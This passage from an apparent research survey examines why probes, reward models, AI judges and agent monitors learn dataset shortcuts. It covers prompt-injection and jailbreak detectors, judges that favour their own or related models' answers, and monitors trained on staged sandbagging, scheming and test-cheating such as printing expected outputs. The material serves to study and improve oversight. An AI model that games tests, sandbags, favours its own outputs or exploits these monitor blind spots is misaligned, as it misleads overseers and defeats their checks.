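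Fomin trained a classifier to identify which dataset each example came from. Its accuracy was 89.1% using the activations and 96.6% using the autoencoder features, compared with 5.6% for guessing. Fomin then deleted from the activations the 16 directions that contributed most to these identifications. Detection of LLMail attacks rose by 21.4 points, but detection of InjecAgent attacks fell by 34.4. Deleting 16 random directions instead changed the overall result by only 0.02 points. Deleting the directions that identify datasets therefore removes evidence that helps the probe detect attacks, along with the shortcut.

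David and Fomin had more success by changing what the probe reads. They added a short instruction after the user's message asking the language model to label the input as malicious or benign, and had the probe read the activations at the end of that instruction. On Llama, the average AUROC over nine held-out attack datasets rose from 0.898 to 0.936. Asking for a label of "A" or "B", without saying what the letters meant, raised it almost as much, to 0.934. The gain was similar on Gemma and very small on Qwen.

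The probes would perform worse in use than these AUROCs suggest. With the cutoff set to flag 1% of harmless prompts, the Llama probe without the added instruction caught 77.7% of AdvBench's harmful requests but only 4.9% of Mosscap's attacks. The instruction raised these figures to 94.4% and 31.6%. David and Fomin claim only that the instruction makes the probe's ranking carry over better between datasets, not that it makes the probe detect harm.

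### New attacks and different labels

The gap between cross-validation and held-out results can reflect more than reliance on origin. A held-out dataset can also contain attacks unlike any in training, which a classifier that judged only content might miss too.

New kinds of attack can by themselves cause a large drop in accuracy. *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* (2026) describes a detector that was 100% accurate on a random tenth of its training pool but 75.5% accurate on a test in which most attacks belonged to three types withheld from training. The 25-point difference probably overstates the effect of the new attack types, because 70.1% of the prompts in the random test began with the same 50 characters as a training prompt.

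Fomin looked at novelty by holding out whole categories of attack. Accuracy on each category was:

| Category | One dataset held out | Whole category held out |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 71.1% | 44.6% |
| Jailbreaks | 70.8% | 69.8% |
| Indirect prompt injections | 62.3% | 61.6% |
| Harmless prompts | 94.2% | 90.5% |

Novelty clearly matters for harmful requests. The two datasets in this category, AdvBench and HarmBench, contain similar requests, and the probe did 26.5 points better on one when it had trained on the other.

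For jailbreaks and indirect injections, training on other datasets in the same category helped by only about a point. The probe may have learned mostly what was peculiar to each dataset, so little transferred. Or the categories may be too broad. One of the two jailbreak datasets consists largely of role-play, while HiddenLayer describes the other, Yanismiraoui, as short and simple injection attempts in several European languages. Even a classifier that ignores origin completely may not learn much about one from the other. Some datasets outside these categories also contain jailbreaks, so the probe had probably seen some even when the whole jailbreak category was left out of training.

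The definition of an attack also varies between datasets. According to HiddenLayer, prompts labelled benign in Jayavibhav contain no injection but may still provoke toxic output. The malicious prompts in Deepset mostly try to elicit politically biased statements. A classifier trained on AdvBench learns that a request for toxic content is malicious, and will then be marked wrong for flagging a similar request in Jayavibhav. Changing the classifier can't fix this because the labels contradict each other, so the builder has to relabel the data under one definition before interpreting the held-out scores.

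The datasets that contain both labels provide a further check, because recognising the dataset isn't enough to know the label. Fomin found an average gap of 12.5 points on five such datasets, with a range of 3.4 to 22.2, so single-label datasets cannot be the whole explanation. Fomin also gives a figure of 41.1 points with BIPIA included, but this doesn't fit the main results. The Llama probe was 63.1% accurate on held-out BIPIA, so the gap there could be at most 37 points.

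Even the 12.5 points may partly reflect origin. The harmful and harmless halves of a mixed dataset can come from different authors, prompts or older collections, and a classifier trained on it can learn to tell those sources apart. Jayavibhav, which is half harmful and half harmless, had one of the largest drops. The results don't show whether training on it taught the probe about attacks, the dataset's own definition of an attack, or how the two halves were put together.

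Fomin's experiments therefore can't show how much of the gap is due to shortcuts and how much is due to novelty. A builder could separate the two better by collecting the same types of attack from two sources and labelling both under one definition. The builder could then test on known attack types from the new source, which would mainly show the effect of origin, and on new attack types from the old source, which would mainly show the effect of novelty.

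### Dataset identity and machine authorship

A dataset's identity includes its topics, formatting, language and system prompts as well as its authors. Fomin's overview of the 18 datasets lists their sources, sizes and attack types, but not who or what wrote them. Other sources make authorship clear for only a few. In *SafetyPrompts*, a review of 144 open safety datasets, Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues (2024) record that Gandalf and Mosscap came from public competitions. LLMail also came from a public challenge, although contestants may have used AI to write some of their attacks. Enron consists of emails from a company that collapsed in 2001, so people wrote them.

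People wrote both Mosscap, which contains only attacks, and Enron, which contains only harmless text. A probe can separate the two easily, but it can't be relying on machine authorship to do so. Such pairs are probably common in safety data. Röttger and colleagues found that language models had generated all the prompts in 21 of the 102 datasets released since 2023, while people had written about half of the full 144. The gaps of 8.0 to 16.5 points are evidence of differences between datasets in general. They don't measure how much a classifier relies on whether a person or a machine wrote the text.

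Holding out whole datasets can fail to reveal that a classifier relies on provenance. Suppose a builder has five harmful datasets, all written by one language model, and five harmless ones, all written by people. Authorship still matches harm in the other nine whichever dataset the builder leaves out. A classifier that detects only machine writing would then score perfectly on every held-out dataset. The builder needs harmless machine-written text or harmful human-written text to expose it, as in a crossed test set.

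Overlap between datasets causes a similar problem on a smaller scale. In Röttger and colleagues' review, 34 of the 59 datasets from 2024 took some or all of their prompts from older ones. If a held-out dataset closely resembles one used in training, the classifier has in effect already seen it. Fomin found that 10.5% of the benchmark's prompts had exact copies in another dataset. All of these were harmless, so the held-out results for harmless prompts are probably a little too good.

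### Wording and meaning in probes for harmful prompts

*False Sense of Security* tests a simpler and more extreme case. It trains each probe on only two datasets, one all harmful and one all harmless, so a probe can label every example correctly by recognising which dataset it came from. The probes were more than 98% accurate on random test splits.

The researchers compared these probes with naive Bayes classifiers that used only counts of words and short phrases. The naive Bayes classifiers were 84% to 100% accurate, and usually above 95%, so the two datasets in each pair were easy to tell apart by vocabulary. The probes may still have relied on something else, since two classifiers can reach the same score using different evidence.

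The cross-dataset experiment is more informative. The researchers trained probes on seven language models, using Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions, as the harmless data. The harmful data came from either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions. They then tested the probes on harmful requests from HarmBench and AdvBench and on harmless prompts from Dolly, another instruction collection. The largest model of each family flagged these shares of the prompts, calculated here from the reported accuracies:

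| Model and harmful training data | Accuracy, random split | Dolly (harmless) flagged | HarmBench flagged | AdvBench flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B, BeaverTailsEval | 99.6% | 14.4% | 13.0% | 16.7% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4% | 5.4% | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| Gemma-3-27B, BeaverTailsEval | 100.0% | 20.8% | 16.5% | 21.7% |
| Gemma-3-27B, ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4% | 10.2% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
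| Qwen2.5-72B, BeaverTailsEval | 99.6% | 12.4% | 21.0% | 36.2% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4% | 5.2% | 2.5% | 6.9% |

In five of the six rows, the probe flagged harmless Dolly prompts more often than harmful HarmBench ones. A low detection rate could mean that the cutoff was too high for the new data, but lowering the cutoff may not fix this problem. The form of the prompts may explain part of it. AdvBench and Alpaca consist largely of commands, while ForbiddenQuestions, as its name suggests, consists of questions. A probe trained on ForbiddenQuestions and Alpaca could have learned to classify commands as harmless.

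More varied training data seems to help. A probe on Llama-3.1-8B caught 41.7% of AdvBench's requests after training on BeaverTailsEval and Alpaca. Fomin's probe on the same model caught 90.8% after training on all the other datasets in the benchmark. The comparison isn't exact, because Fomin used a different kind of linear classifier and included HarmBench, the dataset most closely related to AdvBench, in the training data. The improvement on HarmBench was smaller, from 29.0% to 42.8%.

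As noted earlier, the probes in *False Sense of Security* still flagged most malicious prompts after GPT-4o had made the content innocent and kept the grammar. The researchers then had GPT-4o paraphrase these cleaned prompts, keeping their innocent meaning but changing the phrasing. On AdvBench, the probes' accuracy changed as follows:

| Model | Original (harmful) | Cleaned (harmless) | Cleaned and paraphrased (harmless) |
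|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 99.0% | 24.4% | 82.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.5% | 20.6% | 96.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 99.5% | 26.4% | 99.8% |

In the last two columns, the meaning stayed harmless but the phrasing changed, and so did most of the verdicts. This is strong evidence that phrasing influenced the probes, but weaker evidence that they did not use meaning, because the comparison has no harmful prompts paraphrased in the same way. A probe that flagged such prompts would be using content as well as phrasing. The cross-dataset results suggest that many of these probes would instead classify them as harmless, as they would any prompt with unfamiliar phrasing.

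The probes also reacted to individual words. They wrongly flagged 40% to 80% of the safe prompts in XSTest, which include questions such as how to kill a Python process. Reading a different layer of the language model or using a model without safety training made little difference to the failures on new datasets. Replacing the linear classifier with a small neural network didn't prevent the errors on cleaned prompts.

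Other probes have used more than vocabulary. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), probes trained on XSTest reached AUROCs of 0.878 to 0.931 on that benchmark, while the best classifier that used only the text's words or length reached 0.728. XSTest's safe and unsafe prompts both contain alarming words, so the probes must have used something else to separate them.

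Much of that advantage disappeared on OR-Bench, which other authors created by a different method. The probes' AUROCs there ranged from 0.669 to 0.840, compared with 0.640 for the text classifier. A cutoff that caught 90% of XSTest's unsafe prompts caught only 19% to 34% of OR-Bench's toxic ones. Training on both safe and unsafe prompts that contained alarming words had made the probes less dependent on those words, but their scores still depended heavily on which dataset a prompt came from.

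The language models themselves seem to have the information that the probes lack. *False Sense of Security* asked three of the models directly whether prompts were safe, and they were right for at least 96.5% of the prompts in each of four datasets. The paper concludes that the models understand harmfulness and that the probes fail to use this understanding. But the models judged only the original prompts, and the harmful ones came from AdvBench and HarmBench, whose wording is often openly incriminating. The models might also have relied on wording, and a test on the cleaned prompts would have shown whether they did.

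Asking a model directly also works much worse on other attacks. In Fomin's benchmark, Llama-3.1-8B caught 85.8% of harmful requests when asked to judge them, but only 7.1% of indirect injections. On a smaller set of prompts, changing the model's instructions raised its detection rate for indirect injections from 11% to 93%. With the instructions that gave 93%, it also flagged 18.9% of all harmless prompts and 91.1% of the harmless emails in BIPIA.

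## Checking whether reward models and AI judges recognise the author

Developers use both reward models and AI judges to compare answers. An AI judge is usually a language model with no special training for the task. A developer shows it two answers and asks it to choose one. Language models write most of the answers that reward models and AI judges compare, so the most important question about an answer's origin is which model wrote it. A reward model or judge is faulty if it prefers an author's answers more than their quality justifies.

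### How preference training rewards recognising the author

The formula introduced earlier for fitting a reward model's score r to people's choices, σ(r(A) − r(B)), is called the Bradley–Terry model. If people preferred answer y⁺ to answer y⁻ for a prompt x, the loss for that pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gives to their choice:

−log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) )

Training lowers the average loss over all pairs. A reward model that gives both answers the same score has a loss of log 2, or about 0.69. The loss approaches zero as the preferred answer's score rises further above the other's.

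Suppose every training pair compares an answer from model M with one from model N, and people prefer M's answer 80% of the time. A reward model that detects M's style but not quality could give all of M's answers a fixed bonus b. Its average loss is −0.8 log σ(b) − 0.2 log σ(−b), which is lowest when b is log 4, or about 1.39. This bonus reduces the loss from 0.69 to 0.50, and the reward model picks the preferred answer 80% of the time.

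If the reward model later learns something about quality but keeps the bonus, a good answer from N starts 1.39 points behind. When the content alone would favour N's answer by 3 to 1, the bonus changes the odds to 4 to 3 in favour of M's. When both answers come from M, the bonus cancels out.

The reward model can learn to do better only from the 20% of pairs in which N wrote the better answer. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) point out in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* that preference data can't separate the effects of two features of a text that always occur together. If M always won, the data wouldn't show whether people liked M's style or the quality of its answers.

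### What reward models memorise

Verhoeven and colleagues looked for cues of this kind in two collections of human preferences, PRISM and COMMUNITY. In PRISM, about 1,400 people chatted with language models and rated the answers from 1 to 100. The first message in each conversation received up to four answers from a pool of 21 models, and the model with the highest-rated answer wrote all the later answers. In COMMUNITY, people chose the best of four answers written by the same Llama model. PRISM supplied 57,900 pairs and COMMUNITY 137,000.

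For each collection, the researchers trained reward models on 25 subsets of the data, with each pair included in 20 subsets and held out of the other five. They kept all of a person's pairs together, so a reward model couldn't learn someone's tastes from one pair and apply them to a held-out one.

They defined memorisation as the average probability that the reward models gave to the person's choice when the pair was in the training data, minus the average when it was not. If the averages are 0.9 and 0.4, memorisation is 0.5, and the reward models got the pair right only because they had seen it. If both are 0.9, memorisation is zero, because the reward models could predict the choice from patterns learned from other pairs.

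The researchers then trained a small neural network to predict these quantities from features of each pair, and measured how much each group of features contributed to the predictions. The main results for PRISM were as follows, with larger numbers meaning more influence:

| Features | Performance on pairs in training | Performance on held-out pairs | Memorisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which models wrote the answers | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.45 |
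| How strongly the person preferred one answer | 0.35 | 0.11 | 0.25 |
| Length and complexity | 0.15 | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| Refusals, disclaimers and similar behaviour | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.13 |

Model identity was the strongest determinant of all three, although the reward models never received the name of the model that wrote each text and had to infer it from the text. On its own, model identity explained only 2% of the variation in memorisation, compared with 21% for the strength of the person's preference, so it probably affects memorisation mostly in combination with other features.

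Relying on the author is partly reasonable. The reward models ranked the 21 models much as people did, with rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.85. If two answers look equally good, it makes sense to favour the one from the model that usually writes better answers.

Judging an answer by its author fails when a disfavoured model writes the better answer. The reward models did moderately worse on such pairs if they had trained on them, and much worse if they hadn't, especially when the better answer came from one of the least popular models. They seem to have learned a general rule about which models are good and then memorised the exceptions.

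Pairs with two answers from the same model were also harder, particularly for reward models that had trained on them. This is consistent with the reward models relying on authorship, but two answers from one model may also be closer in quality. These pairs matter a great deal in practice because, when developers use a reward model to train a language model, that model writes all the answers being compared. A bonus for another author's style can't identify the best answer, but the language model may earn a higher score by drifting towards that style.

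Using a single author doesn't remove every clue to origin. In COMMUNITY, the reward models did much worse on held-out pairs from people with at most a secondary education. Their English and topics were similar to everyone else's, but nearly all had joined in a second wave of recruitment. Verhoeven and colleagues conclude that the reward models had memorised a trait of this group from its prompts and preferences.

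#### Refusals

In PRISM, when one answer complied with the request and the other didn't, the reward models were substantially worse at predicting people's choices if people preferred the refusal. Disclaimers and similar signs of non-compliance were associated with high memorisation, so the reward models learned a general preference for compliance and had to memorise the cases where people wanted a refusal.

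A reward model with this habit could give a high score to a harmful answer when given a new dangerous request. The results don't show how often this would happen, because they pool all kinds of prompts. PRISM's conversations were open-ended or about values and controversial topics, so many of the refusals probably weren't responses to dangerous requests. In COMMUNITY, pairs that differed in this way were too rare for reliable estimates.

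#### Why the analysis is not causal

All these findings are associations. The researchers didn't change an answer's author while keeping its quality the same, so part of the apparent effect of authorship could come from differences in quality that their features didn't capture. The features together explained 39% of the variation in memorisation in PRISM. The estimates are also noisy because there were only five held-out runs per pair.

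The reward models had 1 billion parameters, far fewer than most reward models in use. A smaller experiment with 3 billion parameters gave nearly the same ranking of features, but this is only weak evidence about much larger models.

### Comparing reward models with human ratings

To tell whether a reward model overrates an author, a builder needs an outside measure of how good that author is. *CHARM* (Zhu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) used ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from anonymous models. The ratings imply how often one model should beat another. For example, a 100-point lead corresponds to winning 64% of comparisons.

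Zhu and colleagues had five reward models score many language models' answers to 805 prompts. The scores broadly agreed with human ratings of the language models, but some models scored much higher than their ratings justified. The largest mismatch was for Gemma-2-9b-it-SimPO, a small model. The overrated models had all been trained on preference data, so they may have picked up the stylistic habits that the reward models had learned to score highly.

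The researchers corrected this by shifting all the overrated model's scores by the same amount, chosen so that its win rate against a reference model matched the win rate from human judgments. They used the shifted scores to relabel pairs of answers from the two models, then trained the reward model further on the new labels. The accuracy of one reward model, Skywork, rose from 69.9% to 71.5% on RM-Bench, which tests whether a reward model can choose the better of two answers. Training on the same pairs with the original labels gave 70.0%, so the correction explains most of the gain. Skywork's accuracy on safety questions barely changed, from 95.9% to 95.8%.

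The correction also brought the win rates of two other language models closer to the human win rates, although neither model had been used to calculate it. But a fixed shift penalises an overrated model's good answers as much as its bad ones. It can also reverse a stylistic preference. Emojis were 2.38 times as common in preferred answers as in rejected ones before the relabelling, and 0.61 times as common after it.

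### Five traits of machine writing

A reward model or AI judge can favour an author just because it recognises that author's habits. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested whether these models overvalue five traits common in machine writing: length, structure (such as bulleted lists), jargon, sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and vagueness.

For each trait, a language model rewrote answers to 100 questions to show more of the trait, then rewrote the results to remove it. The two rewrites were compared with each other because comparing a rewrite with the original answer would have mixed the effect of the trait with side effects of rewriting. Three people judged each pair, and the majority verdict served as the human preference.

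The researchers tested four reward models and three AI judges. On average, the models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs. The reward models disagreed on more than half of the pairs for vagueness and jargon, worse than chance. The AI judges chose the sycophantic answer about 75% to 85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time.

A strong preference for a trait isn't always a mistake. The reward models chose the structured answer 89.5% of the time, but people usually preferred it too, and the models disagreed with people on only about 15% of these pairs. A builder therefore needs human judgments of the edited answers before deciding whether to correct a preference.

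The training data probably encouraged some of these preferences. In a sample of 2,500 pairs from the data used to train all four reward models, annotators chose the structured answer 65.5% of the time when only one answer was structured. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%. The reward models' preference for jargon was much stronger than this slight imbalance would justify.

To repair the reward models, Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for training pairs in which neither answer showed a given trait. They rewrote the rejected answer to add the trait and kept the other answer as the preferred one. After further training on these pairs, average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, but the results varied by trait:

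| Trait | Change in disagreement with people |
|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.8 points |
| Jargon | −17.1 points |
| Length | −3.4 points |
| Sycophancy | +3.8 points |
| Structure | +4.7 points |

The last two traits, sycophancy and structure, got worse because the reward models had not been overvaluing them. The models already chose sycophantic answers less often than people did, and structured answers about as often. With 100 pairs per trait, the smaller changes could also be due to chance.

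### AI judges and their own writing

*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) is the best-known early study of AI judges comparing their own answers with someone else's. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 each summarised news articles, then chose which of two summaries was better and, separately, which one they had written. GPT-4 could tell its own summaries from those of people and the other two models with 73.5% accuracy. All three models tended to prefer their own.

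The researchers then trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to be better or worse at recognising their own summaries. The better a model became at this, the more it preferred its own summaries. The researchers also labelled each summary with its author, then swapped the labels. After the swap, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 preferred the summary wrongly labelled as their own on one of the two sets of articles. The swap made no clear difference on the other set or for Llama 2.

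Panickssery and colleagues acknowledge that the correlation doesn't prove that recognition causes the preference. The study also had no objective measure of which summary was better, so a judge that preferred its own summary could sometimes have been right.

#### Tasks with known answers

*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) avoided this problem by using mathematics, factual questions and programming tasks, whose answers can be checked. In pairs with exactly one correct answer, when Qwen2.5-72B chose its own answer to a mathematics problem, it was right 96.6% of the time. But when its own answer was wrong, it still chose it 86% of the time.

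Both figures can be high because a strong model is rarely the one that made the mistake. The second figure suggests serious favouritism, but it could also arise because a model that got a problem wrong can't recognise the correct answer, whoever wrote the wrong one.

In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026), Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues tested this explanation by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. If the judge is merely confused, it should choose the replacement about as often as its own answer. About half of the earlier findings they rechecked were no longer statistically significant after this correction.

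Their results for Qwen2.5 judges on AlpacaEval, a set of open-ended requests, show how much the correction matters. Three other language models decided which answer was worse:

| Judge's size (parameters) | Probability of choosing its own worse answer | Excess over other models' worse answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 49.8% | −0.2 points |
| 1.5 billion | 48.7% | −0.4 points |
| 3 billion | 41.4% | −2.3 points |
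| 7 billion | 37.6% | 4.9 points |
| 14 billion | 24.9% | 9.2 points |
| 32 billion | 22.3% | 11.9 points |

In the uncorrected figures, the smallest judges appear to favour their own answers most. After the correction, only the three largest judges do so, and the effect grows with size. Some of this remaining preference may still be due to quality, because the correction matches answers only by whether they lost to the same competitor, and a strong model's losing answer may be better than a weak model's.

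Chen and colleagues found that judges chose their own wrong answers less often when they reasoned at length before deciding. Roytburg and colleagues found only limited evidence that reasoning reduced this bias after their correction, so reasoning may help mainly by making judges more accurate.

#### Preference for a model's relatives

Judges can favour other models from their own family as well as themselves, so avoiding self-evaluation may not be enough. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) had judges from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi families compare answers from all four families, without showing any judge its own answers. The judges made 9,312 judgments in total.

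The obvious way to measure favouritism is to subtract a judge's average support for the other families from its support for its own. But this makes the judge from the strongest family look biased simply because that family's answers are better. Awuni and colleagues instead kept the answers the same and changed the judge:

family preference = support from the same-family judge − average support from the other judges

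The two methods give very different results, in percentage points:

| Family | Same judge, different authors | Same author, different judges |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | 6 | 3 |
| Qwen | 16 | 8 |
| Gemma | 6 | 8 |
| Yi | 0 | 8 |

The first method makes Qwen look heavily biased and Yi unbiased. Under the second method, the two are equally biased. Yi's answers were weaker, which had hidden its judge's preference for them.

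Familiarity may explain much of the family effect. Judges gave about twice as much probability to the words in answers from their own model family as to the words in other answers. When Awuni and colleagues accounted for this difference, the estimated family effect fell by 61%, though the analysis can't show that familiarity was the cause. If it was, hiding the author's name wouldn't remove the bias, because the wording would still be familiar.

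To check for differences in quality, two people compared some of the same answers without knowing who wrote them. Accounting for their verdicts didn't reduce the family effect, but they agreed on only two thirds of the items, so some differences in quality may have gone unnoticed. The AI judges also chose a different winner in 55.4% of cases when the same two answers swapped places.

#### Labels and context

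A judge may also react to what it is told about the author. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) had models judge selections instead of written answers, so that style couldn't reveal who had made them. Self-preference disappeared when the judges had no information about the source. But they scored a selection higher when it was labelled as their own and lower when it was labelled as another's, whether or not the label was true.

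A text's position in a conversation can have the same effect as a label. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) reports that language models often rated an action more favourably when it appeared as their own earlier turn. The effect was strongest for actions the model had just generated, and small or absent for actions by people or other models. A test that uses only stored examples from other authors can therefore miss the effect. A builder can reduce the risk by presenting each action in a fresh conversation, without saying who took it.

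### Balancing style with answers to other prompts

The repairs described so far require the builder to know which author or trait the reward model overvalues. In *RRM*, Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) proposed a more general method, based on the fact that an answer keeps its style but loses its usefulness when paired with the wrong prompt.

For each training example, the method borrows the preferred and rejected answers from two other examples, chosen at random. It then adds 14 new comparisons:

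1. Each of the prompt's own two answers beats each of the four borrowed answers, which gives eight comparisons.
2. Any two borrowed answers tie, which gives six more.

In these comparisons, an answer in the favoured author's style loses whenever it was written for a different prompt, so the style no longer predicts the winner. The researchers added only comparisons that an ordinary reward model got wrong by a clear margin, which increased the training set from 700,000 pairs to 2.4 million.

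The resulting reward model did better overall on RewardBench, a test of how well reward models choose between two answers, but worse in two of the four categories:

| Category | Ordinary training | With added comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 97.8% | 96.5% |
| Difficult chat | 51.5% | 65.6% |
| Safety | 78.5% | 83.9% |
| Reasoning | 94.6% | 90.6% |
| Average | 80.6% | 84.2% |

The researchers also planted a shortcut by adding "Sure, here is the response:" to the start of 10% of the preferred answers in the training data. They then added the phrase to a random subset of new answers and had each reward model pick the best of 8 or 64. The model trained with the added comparisons was less likely to pick answers with the phrase.

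The method can leave some of the influence of style in place, although Liu, Xiong and colleagues argue that it removes it altogether. The original pairs are still in the training data, and the favoured author still wins most of them. A reward model could get all the new comparisons right by checking whether each answer fits the prompt, and still use the author's style to choose between two answers that both fit.

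The method also assumes that a rejected answer is at least acceptable. In safety data, the rejected answer may be instructions for making a weapon, which the first rule would label as better than a harmless answer to a different question. The safety score rose anyway, but a builder could avoid the problem by leaving harmful rejected answers out of the new comparisons.

### Giving less weight to pairs that depend on style

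Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *DynaCF*, change how much each pair counts in training. The method has four steps:

1. Before training, use fixed rules to make versions of each preferred answer with plainer formatting, less padding or fewer stock phrases.
2. During training, measure the preferred answer's lead over the rejected one, first with the original text and then with each plainer version.
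3. Calculate a sensitivity score s from the average change in the lead, plus a penalty if the rejected answer moves ahead.
4. Multiply the pair's loss by 1 − s, or by 0.1 if that is larger.

If the preferred answer leads by 1.4 points with its original formatting and 0.9 with plain formatting, s is 0.5 and the pair counts half as much as usual. If the lead doesn't change, the pair keeps its full weight.

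Liu, Miao and colleagues trained two sizes of reward model on the same preference data, with and without the method. On RM-Bench, the results were:

| Reward model | Training | Easy | Hard | Safety | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Ordinary | 91.3% | 41.3% | 80.5% | 69.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | Reweighted | 91.1% | 50.0% | 88.7% | 73.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | Ordinary | 90.3% | 49.8% | 90.2% | 72.2% |
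| Qwen3-8B | Reweighted | 90.4% | 54.4% | 91.3% | 74.2% |

Both improved most on hard pairs, where surface features are a poor guide to quality. But the smaller reward model started below the 50% accuracy expected from guessing and ended no better than that.

The weights have to change during training. When the researchers calculated them only once, before training, the smaller model's overall accuracy fell to 66.4%, below that of ordinary training. The reward model hadn't learned any shortcuts at that point, so the scores couldn't show which pairs would encourage them.

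The method can only detect reliance on features that its rules change. Plainer formatting leaves most of an author's word choice intact, and Sun and colleagues could still identify which chatbot wrote an answer after another model had paraphrased it. The rules also change only the preferred answers, so they miss cues in the rejected ones. Neither *RRM* nor *DynaCF* tests whether the repaired reward model still favours particular authors.

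### Holding out models and comparing same-author pairs

A builder can run that test on any preference data that records which model wrote each answer. The first step is to count how often each model wins, then compare the reward model with a weak baseline that always picks the answer from the model that wins more often.

The next step is to separate the pairs by author. Here are invented results for two reward models, using the earlier example in which M wins 80% of the time:

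| Test pairs | Relies heavily on the author | Judges only content |
|---|---|---|
| M against N, M's answer better | 97% | 75% |
| M against N, N's answer better | 22% | 75% |
| All M against N pairs | 82% | 75% |
| Both answers from the same model | 60% | 75% |

The first reward model would score higher on an ordinary test, even though it usually fails when N writes the better answer and is much worse at comparing two answers from the same model. Same-author pairs can be harder for other reasons, so the builder should compare them with different-author pairs in which people's preferences were about as strong. PRISM's ratings make this possible, although most of its same-author pairs come from later in a conversation, which may also affect the results.

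Verhoeven and colleagues recommend testing on models whose answers were not in the training data. This works like the leave-one-dataset-out test, except that the builder removes every pair containing an answer from one model from the training data, and repeats this for each model. Removing a whole model family at a time is safer, because related models may write alike. For comparison, the builder should train another reward model on a training set of the same size that includes the family, and test both on the same pairs.

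Pairs in which both answers come from the missing family show whether the reward model can rank an unfamiliar author's work. Pairs with one answer from the missing family and one from a familiar family show whether it undervalues unfamiliar writing. Each group should include pairs in which people preferred a refusal. These should be scored separately, because a reward model could do well on average and still favour harmful compliance.

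AI judges are usually already trained, so the builder can't remove a model family from their training data. Instead, the builder can have judges from several families compare the same unlabelled answers in both orders, as Awuni and colleagues did. Where the correct answers are known, the builder can also replace a judge's own wrong answers with other models' wrong answers, to distinguish favouritism from an inability to solve the problem.

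## Checking monitors trained or tested on staged misbehaviour

A monitor of AI agents has to catch behaviour that its builder may almost never see. In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) had a small language model, Qwen3-8B, write programs for competition problems and looked for shortcuts, such as printing the expected answers to the visible tests instead of computing them. With neutral instructions and tests that it couldn't edit, the model took a shortcut in only 37 of 4,000 runs. At that rate, collecting 1,000 examples would take about 108,000 runs, and somebody would have to check every one.

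Developers usually stage the misbehaviour they use to train and test monitors. They instruct an agent to misbehave, or have a language model write a fictional record of an agent misbehaving. A monitor trained on these examples can score well by detecting signs of staging, but it then misses real misbehaviour, which lacks those signs. Testing on more staged examples won't reveal the problem.

### On-policy and off-policy text

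On-policy text is text that the monitored model generated itself. Off-policy text comes from another model or from a person. Staging is a separate matter, since a model can also misbehave in its own words because somebody told it to:

| | Somebody asked for the misbehaviour | Nobody asked for it |
|---|---|---|
| On-policy | The monitored model cheats on tests after an instruction to pass them by any means | The monitored model cheats despite neutral instructions |
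| Off-policy | Another model writes an imaginary record of an agent that cheats | Another model cheats despite neutral instructions |

Imaginary records are the easiest to produce, but the monitor has to detect misbehaviour that the monitored model itself produces without being asked. If it fails to, it may have relied on the other writer's style, on the effects of being told to misbehave, or on both.

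Off-policy text is an extra problem for probes. To get activations for text that another model wrote, the builder feeds it to the monitored model, which processes words it might never have generated. A monitor that reads only text avoids this problem but can still pick up the other model's style.

### What staging leaves behind

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) illustrates the problem of training probes on another model's writing. The researchers wanted the probes to detect sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming. They trained the probes on Llama-3.1-8B's answers to school mathematics problems, after prompting it to sandbag in some cases and not in others. Llama was weaker than the models under investigation, so even its honest answers might have looked like underperformance. Using the investigated models' own answers would also have been a problem, because the team had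 no tasks on which it could be sure those models were trying.

Sometimes the label records which model wrote the text. Jiang and colleagues describe an earlier monitor, by Wilhelm and colleagues, that was trained on trajectories labelled by whether a cheating or a control version of a model had generated them. Any difference between the two versions would then help the monitor predict the label, even in runs where the cheating version behaved honestly.

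An instruction to misbehave can leave traces even after the builder deletes it from the record. Storf and colleagues read their monitors' explanations of successful detections and found that one cue was an occasional comment or name in the agent's code that referred to making the behaviour "subtle". An agent ordered to pursue a secret task has an obvious reason to write such a comment, but it isn't clear how often an agent that schemed unprompted would do so.

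Length can also reveal that a trajectory was staged. Storf and colleagues generated trajectories using two methods, with median lengths of about 4,500 and 21,800 tokens. If all the scheming examples had come from one method and all the honest ones from the other, length alone would have separated most of them. The researchers avoided this by using each method to generate both scheming and honest examples.

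Staged settings often look artificial too, with tidy files and users who behave oddly. This matters most when a builder combines staged misbehaviour with records of honest behaviour from real use, because a monitor can then treat an artificial setting as a sign of misbehaviour. If the honest records are also staged, the monitor can't use the setting to tell them apart, although it may still do worse on real work.

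### Probes that depend on what the text gives away

*Linear probes rely on textual evidence* examines probes that are meant to detect sandbagging, sycophancy and bias. In these tests, the text often revealed the behaviour, for example in the system prompt or the model's written reasoning. Filtering out the revealing text lowered the probes' AUROC by 8 to 38 points, depending on the setting.

The researchers also trained models to show a behaviour without ever stating it. The probes did much worse on these models than in the unfiltered tests:

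| Behaviour | Unfiltered tests | Models that never state the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
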